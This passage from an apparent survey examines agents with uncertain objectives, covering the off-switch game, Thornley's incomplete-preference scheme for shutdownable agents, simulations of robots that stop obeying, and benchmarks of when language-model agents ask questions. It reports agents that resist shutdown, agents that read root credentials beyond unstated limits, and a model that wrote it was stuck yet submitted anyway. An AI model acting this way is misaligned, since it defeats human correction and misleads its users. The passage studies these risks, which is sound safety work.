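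Regan and Boutilier's system also uses the calculation to choose yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given amount. It asks about rewards that matter to its current policy or to the policy it could most regret not choosing. In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, the ranges of possible rewards still had about 68 percent of their original total length. A strategy that always asked about the widest range shortened them to about 16 percent but reduced regret more slowly.

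In a larger test, the system had to allocate computing resources among servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. It asked about 12 percent of them and reduced regret almost to zero within 200 questions. A maximin system asked about 68 percent and did worse.

So an agent can learn to act well for someone while remaining unsure of most of what that person wants. This makes it easier for agents to agree on what to do than to agree on objectives. However, Regan and Boutilier's simulated users always answered truthfully. The exact calculation was also feasible only for small problems, though an approximation was much faster.

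### When free information looks bad

Asking was not free in the worked case, but agents with credal sets may have reason to refuse even free information, because Good's theorem covers only expected utility maximizers. Neth cites papers by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008) and by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) on how the theorem fails for agents with credal sets.

An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an adviser's new client is equally likely to want A or B, so the adviser's credence that the client wants A is exactly 0.5. The payoffs are as before. A colleague offers to tell her, for free, whether the new client wants the same thing as the previous one. She has heard only rumors about the previous client, so her credence that he wanted A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The two clients' preferences are independent.

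If the colleague says "the same", her credence that the new client wants A becomes her credence that the previous one did, which is 0.3 to 0.7. If he says "different", her credence also becomes 0.3 to 0.7. Philosophers call this dilation, because either answer turns an exact probability into a range. If she follows Γ-maximin, she will hold back and lose 1. Without the answer, she would have served A or B at an expected value of 0. She would therefore give up anything up to 1 to avoid hearing the answer.

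Good's proof fails here because it uses the same probability function for every possible answer. If the answer is "the same", the adviser refuses to serve A because the previous client's chance of wanting it may have been only 0.3. If the answer is "different", she refuses because that chance may have been 0.7. No single function in her credal set supports both refusals. Mogensen reports Bradley and Steele's finding that Γ-maximin may require an agent to pay to avoid free information, while maximality permits this without requiring it.

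Information can also look bad to an agent with precise probabilities if it is averse to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. If its credence in A is 0.6, serving A is then worth −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8, so it holds back, which is worth −1.

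Suppose this agent can hear, for free, an answer that is right 65 percent of the time. If it hears "A", its credence rises to about 0.74, serving A becomes worth 0.8, and it serves A. If it hears "B", it still holds back. Seen in advance, listening gives it a 39 percent chance of 10, a 47 percent chance of −1 and a 14 percent chance of −10, which is worth

−10 + 0.86² × 9 + 0.39² × 11 ≈ −1.7.

That is less than −1, so the risk-averse agent would rather not hear the answer. An expected utility maximizer with the same beliefs would gain 1 from hearing it. The risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the 14 percent chance that the answer will mislead it into the worst outcome.

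### Whether information aversion prevents deference

Neth uses both kinds of case against the off-switch theorem. An agent that doesn't value learning about people's preferences has no incentive to defer to people to learn them. One of the paper's referees suggested not building such agents. Neth thinks this is reasonable but has a drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want a machine that acts for them to share their attitudes.

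The argument is weaker than it looks if the person never errs. If Rob proposes the hotel to an infallible Alice, she always gets whichever of booking and not booking is better for her. So proposing is at least as good as either alternative on every probability function, and all five rules permit it. If every function gives a nonzero probability to the hotel being good and to its being bad, proposing is strictly better and all five rules recommend it. A risk-averse agent has no reason to object either, since proposing can't turn out worse than the alternatives. The adviser avoided her colleague's message because she would have had to choose again after hearing it, but an agent that defers doesn't choose again.

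Once Alice can make mistakes, aversion to information does matter, as it did for the Γ-maximin agent that would not ask an adviser of uncertain reliability. Neth's argument therefore mostly strengthens the separate point about misleading answers, since it implies that they can deter cautious agents as well as confident ones.

Neth also doubts that real machines could meet Good's condition of being certain to update by conditionalization. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent would admit that its updating might go wrong. If there is any chance of this, there is some situation in which an expected utility maximizer should refuse free information. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether such situations would be common.

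### Choosing when several options remain

Maximality often leaves an agent with several permissible options and no rule for choosing among them. The economist Truman Bewley proposed inertia, under which the agent keeps to the status quo unless some alternative is better on every function in its credal set. In the worked case, an agent that starts by holding back keeps holding back, and one already serving A keeps serving A. Agents with identical beliefs can therefore act differently because their status quo differs. All of them would switch to asking if the person were perfectly reliable, but none would if the person's reliability might be as low as 0.4.

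For a machine that is already running, inertia favors either continuing the task or shutting down, depending on which counts as the status quo. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that some sets of options have no obvious status quo, and instead has the agent choose at random among the remaining options.

Mogensen accepts that maximality gives little guidance, and concludes that a donor who wants to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for special experiences for seriously ill children. The long-run effects of either gift could outweigh the immediate ones, since even a minute change in the risk of human extinction would affect enormous numbers of people. If the evidence is as ambiguous as Mogensen believes, each charity has the higher expected value under some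 functions in the donor's credal set, so maximality permits her to give to either. Mogensen can't prove that her credal set must be that wide, and relies on intuition here.

Maximality never makes an agent prefer one option to another when its beliefs don't support the preference. But it has odd consequences. It permits holding back in the worked case, although no function in the set ranks that option first. It also depends little on where most of the range lies. If the credence in A ran from 0.44 to 0.99, nearly every function would favor serving A, yet maximality would still permit all three options because of the few that put the credence near 0.44.

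E-admissibility avoids the first of these problems, but Mogensen finds it too strict in another way. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function gives both preferences. Maximality allows them, which Mogensen counts in its favor. Γ-maximin strikes Mogensen as too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled maximality out, not that it is right.

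### The case for exact credences

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that such problems count against credal sets themselves. Let H be the claim that A is the right objective, and let the agent's credence in H again run from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays 15 if H is false and costs 10 if H is true. The second pays 15 if H is true and costs 10 if H is false. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

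Each bet, taken alone, has an expected value of anywhere from −2.5 to 7.5. Maximality therefore permits the agent to refuse both bets in turn, giving up a guaranteed gain of 5. An agent with a single credence would never refuse both, because it would refuse the first only if that credence were above 0.6 and the second only if it were below 0.4.

Mogensen describes one of several possible replies, from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Their agent follows Γ-maximin and thinks ahead. It predicts that if it takes the first bet, it will also take the second to secure the 5, and that if it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too. It therefore takes both bets.

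Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) replies by treating the credal set like a vague word such as "tall". An act is definitely permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and definitely impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on only some, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permissible. Refusing either bet alone falls into this third category, but refusing both is definitely impermissible, because it is not permissible on any function in the set.

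Elga's case seems to count more against making each choice in isolation than against having a credal set. An agent that compared whole plans in advance would see that taking both bets is worth 5 on every probability function in the set, while refusing both is worth 0. Elga's case, the coin toss and the unwanted message all show that an agent without exact probabilities often needs to be able to make a plan and keep to it. Even if Rinard's reply is philosophically satisfying, an engineer would still have to decide what a machine does when its options are in the gray area.

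### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

An agent that can't rank serving A against holding back isn't indifferent between them. If it were, any small improvement to holding back would make it prefer holding back. Raising the value of holding back from −1 to −0.5 doesn't create that preference, because serving A may still be worth anything from −4 to 4. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

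Thornley proposes making agents accept shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences. Earlier theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will nearly always care when it shuts down. Even if such an agent valued a short run and a long run equally, a slightly better long run would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent trained this way may prefer more paperclips to fewer in a two-step run, but it has no preference between any two-step run and any three-step run, however many paperclips each yields.

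The next step of the argument is that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. If a spinning wheel determines which flavor of ice cream someone gets, and she has no preference among the flavors, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, Thornley's agent won't give anything up to make a long run more likely.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it. The table gives the number of paperclips in each case, with its probability in brackets.

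| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| Resist | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) |

Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximized the total would resist. Thornley's agent instead compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it always allows shutdown.

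Agents with almost any objective, not just making paperclips, would act alike when someone tries to shut them down, as long as resisting would leave them worse off in this way. They don't need to be unsure of their objectives or think that people know better. This convergence is broad, but it comes from the agents' lack of certain preferences. It also covers only shutdown, since Thornley sets aside whether the agents would let people change their goals.

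Thornley acknowledges exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button simply because the site was convenient. It might also take surviving after it resists as a sign that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips, in which case resisting would no longer look worse for every length of time it might run. Thornley thinks such an agent would devote very few resources to resisting. Another worry is that a clever trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it.

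The proposal may also make agents less useful. Under some further conditions, Thornley's agent adds up its utilities for each possible length of run and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user 1 dollar now, or nothing now and 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. Earning now scores 1 whether the run is short or long, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 if the run is short and 3 if it is long, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. That is sensible if it will almost certainly still be running, but it would also wait if it were 99 percent sure to shut down first, unless its designers had trained it to count later earnings for less.

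In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Thorstad adds that nobody can judge whether that loss is worthwhile without better evidence of how far AI systems would resist shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar goal without leaving anything unranked. Their agent puts obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else and uses its task only to break ties. They argue that a fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough, because the gains from a long enough series of tasks could exceed it.

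### People who can't rank their options

People have incomplete preferences too, and an assistant may misread them. Suppose Alice cares about both convenience and quiet. One hotel scores 8 for convenience and 2 for quiet, and another scores 3 and 7. Neither is better in both respects, so she may have no overall preference between them. If someone makes her choose, she has to weigh convenience against quiet on the spot. If she gives convenience a weight of w and quiet 1 − w, she picks the first hotel when w is above 0.5 and the second when it is below. If w varies a little around 0.5 from day to day, she will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other.

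Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that assumes Alice has a single utility function will mistake this variation in her choices for error. She appears most error-prone when one hotel is more convenient and the other is quieter, although she has made no mistake. By their earlier theorem, a robot certain of a person's utility never defers to someone who makes mistakes. A robot certain of Alice's average weights would therefore stop deferring to her, even though she is perfectly rational, only because she was forced to rank hotels she couldn't compare.

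Benavoli and colleagues think incomparability already affects language models. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. The researchers consider this procedure flawed from the start because it usually doesn't let people say that the answers are incomparable.

Their remedy is to let people say so and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. One option then counts as better than another only if it scores higher on every function. In this version of the game, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, whether or not the robot is certain of that person's utilities. They also expect the robot to defer more often, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one, so it will stay uncertain for longer.

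The repaired result is somewhat weaker than the original, however. Alice keeps the status quo unless the new option is better, which is Bewley's inertia again. If the robot proposes a hotel that she can't compare with her current one, she stays where she is. If the robot books it without asking, she gets an outcome that is neither better nor worse by her own preferences. A robot that respects her incomplete preferences may therefore either defer to her or go ahead, but only in these cases.

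## Simulations of agents given uncertain objectives

Researchers have built agents with uncertain objectives, put them in small simulated worlds and measured their behavior. Across these simulations, agents tend to start with steps that are useful under most of their candidate objectives, and they defer less as they learn. How cautious they are, how much they ask for help and which options they keep open vary much more, because these depend on the designers' choice of prior, model of human behavior and decision rule.

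### Obedience that fades with learning

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person giving orders to a robot. In each round, she orders one of ten actions, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. Each action has ten features, and its value to her is the sum of those features, weighted by how much she cares about each. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She makes mistakes, though large ones are rarer than small ones.

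The robot began by following nearly every order. As it learned the weights, it followed fewer, until it obeyed only when she ordered the best action, which in these simulations was roughly half the time. It also earned her more than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that averages over its beliefs never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn from her orders.

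This is the loss of deference that Yudkowsky warned about, but here the person benefits because the robot's model of her is right.

How soon a robot starts to disobey depends on how it draws inferences. Suppose Rob thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 to Alice, and she orders it to book. If Rob believes she gives the wrong order 30 percent of the time, booking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so Rob refuses if it goes by the average. If it uses maximum likelihood instead, it considers only the value that makes her order most probable, which is 10, and books. If Rob believed she gave the wrong order only 10 percent of the time, booking would be worth 6 on average, and Rob would book under either method.

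Milli and colleagues prove more general versions of both points. If the size of the weights is capped, a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that would be best under some possible set of weights. Its behavior also doesn't change if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. The averaging robot has neither property, even though it would be the best choice if its model were correct. A designer who doubts the model therefore has a reason to prefer the cruder maximum-likelihood method, which defers to people early on.

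The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features that a person might care about. With irrelevant features added, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list, and it still learned to do better than if it had followed every order. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. A robot that knows of fewer features has fewer ways to make sense of the person's orders, so it dismisses more of them as mistakes.

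They also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders whatever it believes, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good list of features should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it concludes that its list is incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

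This kind of check tests the whole list of candidates, which ordinary updating can't do. It should catch Carey's sign error, for example, because an agent with the faulty formula could never explain an order to take the safe act. But it would miss a feature that matters only in situations the first ten orders don't cover.

The simulated person is a formula, and each round is independent of the last, so a mistake in one round can't ruin the next. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) relaxes the second limitation by extending the off-switch game to many steps, where an agent learns when to ask and a person learns when to check. In a small grid world, the agent learned to ask near lava and act alone elsewhere, so its deference depended on where it was rather than on how long it had been learning.

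### Caution in unfamiliar surroundings

The robot in the lava example was crossing grass and dirt to reach a target when it met lava, which its designer had overlooked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on maps that were 5 percent lava and compared its lava crossings with those of a robot that took the written reward literally. When each type of terrain had its own signal, the literal robot could drive straight through the lava, while the other robot reliably avoided it.

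In another simulation, two sensors had always agreed in training, but on the new maps one sensor identified some cells as the target while the other identified them as grass. The literal robot sometimes went to these cells. The cautious robot took into account that the designer could have meant either sensor's reading, so it went to a cell that both identified as the target.

A more realistic version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell and no signal for lava. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the measurements, the cautious robot did about as well as before. When the designer used a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and attached rewards to those labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had not been trained on lava and was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

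The robot plans for the worst case, a rule akin to Γ-maximin, so its choice can depend on where the designer sets the zero point of each reward function. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Crossing a strange patch of ground scores 5 more than staying put under one and 1 less under the other. If the designer sets the score for staying put at 0 under both, the worst case for crossing is −1 and the robot stays. If the designer sets the score for crossing at 0 instead, the worst case for staying is −5 and the robot crosses. An agent that maximized its average score would cross either way, because crossing scores 2 more on average.

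Two robots with the same beliefs and the same pessimistic rule can therefore do opposite things because their designers chose different zero points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points. Using the robot's starting position makes it stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average features of the training environment worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case. Planning for the worst case separately at each step also worked better than planning for it once for the whole route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, still describes several ways to compute a cautious policy, including per-step planning, whole-route planning and comparison with a baseline.

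### When agents ask for help

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually need to ask their designers questions as well as avoid what they didn't recognize. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) gave agents something like the option to ask, without telling them that it was safe. An agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten actions name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters.

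To represent the agent's uncertainty about its objective, the researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions agree for digits but may differ for a boot. The agent repeatedly draws N of the networks and improves its policy for the k networks that give it the lowest scores. This is ordinary averaging when k equals N, and close to planning for the worst case when k is 1 and N is 20.

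An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2 percent of the clothing. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

| | Planning for one picture at a time | Planning for all the pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |

When the agent planned for one letter at a time, the letters it tried to answer by itself tended to look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. On real digits, it asked at most 2 percent of the time. The columns differ greatly because an agent that plans for all the pictures together guards against reward functions that are bad on average across the set, which may not be the worst ones for a particular picture of a boot. The designer's choice of what to treat as a single problem had about as much effect on how often the agent asked as the degree of robustness did.

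In principle, an agent could ask for help here without being pessimistic. If it considered all ten digits equally likely for a boot, each guess would be worth 0.1 on average, less than the certain 0.25 from asking. A single network usually does not treat the digits as equally likely. It extrapolates from the digits it has seen, and it passes up the help if it estimates that even one of the ten guesses is worth more than 0.25.

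Caution also required enough training. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1 percent of the digits, more robust agents were no more likely to ask than less robust ones, because their networks hadn't yet learned that asking earns about the same reward every time. With 10 percent of the digits, more robust agents were again more likely to ask, and the effect was larger than with the full set.

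In another version, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then carried a heavy penalty. The robust agents often asked about clothing when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked, and instead favored answers that would bring only a small penalty if wrong. The researchers also built a driving task in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training. When obstacles later appeared on the road, ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed. Robust agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their candidate reward functions penalized a collision on the road like one in a ditch.

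These agents all faced unfamiliar situations, but their reactions depended on how robust their designers had made them. The experiments also don't show agents gathering information, because "ask for help" gives a fixed reward and nobody answers, so the agent learns nothing. The method covers only uncertainty about rewards, not about how the world works, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues could run it only in worlds small enough to calculate every policy's value exactly.

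### Conflicting evidence about the goal

An agent may also be unsure of its objective because its sources disagree. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system would confidently infer that she prefers toast if it learned from what she says, and cake if it learned from what she does. At least one of these inferences is wrong. Combining the two sources by Bayes' theorem works badly because every candidate objective is very improbable given one source or the other. The researchers therefore look for ways to fall back on a broader set of candidates.

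They compared seven ways of doing this in a simulated kitchen. The agent has flour, which it can irreversibly make into pasta or dough, and it can irreversibly make dough into cake or toast. Both sources give pasta a score of 1, but one gives cake 3 and toast 0, while the other gives cake 0 and toast 3. The agent's planning method discourages any step that would leave the agent less able to satisfy one of its candidate objectives.

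| How the agent combines the sources | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adds the two sets of scores | Makes cake or toast |
| Considers every weighted average of the two sets | Makes dough and stops |
| Also considers taking each food's score from either source | Keeps the flour |

The agent stops at dough because pasta is never the best option under any weighting of the two sources. If the first source gets a weight of w and the second 1 − w, cake scores 3w, toast 3(1 − w) and pasta 1. Either cake or toast always scores at least 1.5, so the agent has no reason to save flour for pasta. An agent that takes each food's score separately from either source also considers the combination of 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. Pasta is best under that combination, so this agent leaves the flour alone.

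All three agents have the same evidence and plan in the same way. Making dough is sensible if Alice wants what at least one of the sources recommends, while keeping the flour is sensible if each source could be wrong about individual foods. Nothing in the kitchen shows which assumption is true, so the designer has to decide how the sources are likely to be wrong.

An agent can also be too unsure to be useful. In another test, both sources favored cake, one with a score of 1 and the other with about 0.1. One method represented the value of cake as a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That leaves a probability of about 22 percent that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent didn't bake one. Agents using the other six methods did.

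Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that compares the behavior each source recommends, not just its scores. It simulates agents that follow one source or the other in varying proportions, then looks for a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Acting on any reward function it produces is guaranteed to be no worse for Alice than acting on the worse of the two sources. The method also worked better than the simpler ones when one source used much larger numbers than the other. An agent using it then usually made dough, though it sometimes did nothing.

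The experiment shows that the prior determines which options an agent protects. It can't show that uncertainty makes agents keep their options open, because the planning method, adapted from Turner's attainable utility preservation, already has that preference built in. The theorem about POWER derives the preference from the prospect of learning the objective, but the agent in the kitchen never learns anything more about what Alice wants.

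### People who are still finding out what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows what she wants. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for one of four options, a robot decides which one she gets, and she finds out whether she likes it. Each option pleases her with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. The robot sees only what she asks for, not whether she was pleased.

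The researchers trained robots to help people who learn in different ways. They compared a robot that models the person's learning correctly with one that assumes she already knows her preferences and makes occasional mistakes. The table shows how many more pleasing outcomes the person gets, on average, with each robot than alone.

| How the person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
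|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has worked best so far | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that pleased her, otherwise switches | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it may be best | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that could still prove good, with some randomness | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot with the wrong assumption is worse than no robot because it mistakes the person's early experiments for settled preferences. If she dislikes the best option on her first try and avoids it, a robot that gives her whatever she requests most often may keep her from ever finding out that she was wrong.

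The person who switches after every disappointment does badly alone because she never settles on anything, but she is the easiest to help. The robot can tell whether a choice pleased her by seeing if she repeats it, so it knows everything she knows and can plan better than she does. With its help, she does almost as well as the best learner does alone. Across a range of strategies, people did better with help the more their first few choices revealed about the best option. The person who made one paperclip and one staple gained in a similar way by acting so that the robot could understand her.

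In one variant, the robot decides in each round whether to act or let the person choose, and its deference takes an unusual form. A robot that models the person as still learning what she likes first tries the options itself so that she can find out. It then lets her choose and watches, and for the remaining rounds it picks the option it believes is best. A robot that assumes she already knows her preferences skips the first stage.

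Taking over at the end resembles the fading obedience in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, but acting before asking is new. In the off-switch game, Alice already knows what the hotel is worth to her. If neither she nor Rob knows, Rob learns little from her answer, and an assistant that wants to serve her may have a reason to let her try the hotel before it asks. This is harmless when she has four options she can try repeatedly, but not when trying something even once could do lasting damage.

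Chan and colleagues simulated people with simple formulas, and nobody knows which formula, if any, describes how real people learn. Assuming the wrong formula sometimes led to bad results even when the robot accounted for the person's learning. For example, a robot trained to help the near-optimal learner made things worse for every simulated person except the one who favors options that could still prove good.

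### A building assistant with more than 10^400 possible goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with such games had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. Both gain 1 point for each correct step, such as placing the right block or breaking a wrong one, and lose 1 point for each incorrect step. The researchers tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

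The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's behavior according to the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, and the person's actions also affected the score, so it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and added hints, the assistant built only 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

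The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program looks ahead, and picks a promising one. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

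The PPO assistant was inactive because it failed to learn, though an observer might have taken its inactivity for caution in the face of an uncertain goal. AssistanceZero had the same uncertainty and payoffs, and it built a quarter of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on the way developers train chatbots and coding tools. One predicts the builder's next action and takes that action when it is confident. The other starts from the same predictions and also learns to imitate an expert human helper.

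| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order was random, and they were not told which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

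The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's comparisons of its responses. They argue that it suits this game poorly, since it is hard to say whether a single step left was better than a step up.

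The assistant helps in several ways that no one programmed. When a person marks out the edge of a house, the assistant digs the foundation. It infers the shape of a roof from the first few blocks and finishes it while the person works elsewhere. In one session it built the walls too high. After the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others.

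Digging the foundation plays the same role as making dough. The assistant doesn't know which of a vast number of houses the person wants, but many of them need a foundation, so it can start before it knows the rest. If we consider only the next block, the assistant does better on average by placing it if it is more than 50 percent sure that the block is right. Assistants with quite different priors over houses could all pass that threshold for the foundation but disagree about the windows. To place decorations, which depend on details of the plan, the assistant needs to know much more about what the person wants.

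The assistant's success also depended on which of the researchers' eight simulated people it trained with. Some planned almost perfectly, others imitated recordings of five real people, and the rest combined imitation with planning. Working alone for ten minutes, real people finished 80 percent of a house. The near-perfect planners finished practically all of it, the best combined model 75 percent and the best imitators about 41 percent. The combined models produced the best assistants overall, and the near-perfect planners produced the worst. A designer who assumed that people are rational, as the simplest version of the off-switch theorem does, would have chosen the near-perfect planners.

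The game does not test whether an assistant gives way when it disagrees with the person. She never tries to switch it off, and she has a fixed plan that she can always see. The assistant treats each block she breaks as evidence about the plan, and while it is still unsure of the plan, it has every reason to follow her lead. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the assistant helped, but not what it would do if it were nearly certain about the height of a wall and she broke a block that it thought belonged there.

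## How language models act when their goals are unclear

AssistanceZero keeps a probability for every block in the finished house, so researchers can see how unsure it is. Developers don't give a language model this kind of explicit prior over objectives, so researchers have to infer its uncertainty from what they left out of its instructions or from what it writes about its doubts.

Both kinds of evidence are indirect. A model may ask a question because it is considering how useful the answer would be, or just because it has learned to ask. If it doesn't ask, it may have missed the gap, or noticed it and guessed. What the model writes doesn't settle which explanation is right. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that in 45 percent of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

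The missing details also usually concern a single task. A coding agent may not know which file format its user wants, yet have no doubt that it should serve the user. This uncertainty counts as objective uncertainty in an assistance game, but it provides little evidence about how a model would act if it doubted its deeper values.

### Asking, guessing and stopping

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models the same unclear office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models clearly do not share a policy on asking questions when a task is unclear.

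*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports differences of similar size in tests that gave agents vague instructions for running software systems. Claude Haiku asked a question in about 40 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent and went ahead in 83 percent. Agents that stopped almost always asked a question or silently left the work undone rather than refusing the task.

The paper attributes the tendency to ask mainly to the model, but the harness, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools, also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 11 percent in another, possibly because OpenAI's has a built-in way to ask.

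A larger experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows what agents ask about. It tested five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, with six flawed versions of each task's instructions. Each version left the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task's full instructions require a precise line count. One flawed version requires only a suitable summary, and another names the file but not what to produce.

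| Flaw in the instructions | Agent asks | Agent finishes | Agent finishes within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

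Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left its task unfinished. But asking accounts for only some of the unfinished tasks. With one pairing of model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished without breaking any limit, and the agent asked a question in only 55 of those 112.

In the bottom row, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions but always broke a limit. They hadn't been told the limits, but in one task they read a packet of root credentials while setting up storage, and an agent with any doubt about whether its user would mind had a reason to ask first. A missing prohibition is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal because the instructions can still look complete, as in the case of the robot whose designer forgot to mention lava.

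Averaged over the six flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 7 percent of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 18 percent. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47 percent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 3 percent in one called OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19 percent) than in NullClaw (11 percent). Most of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw, and among the other three, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. Even so, it's hard to say how often a model asks without naming its harness.

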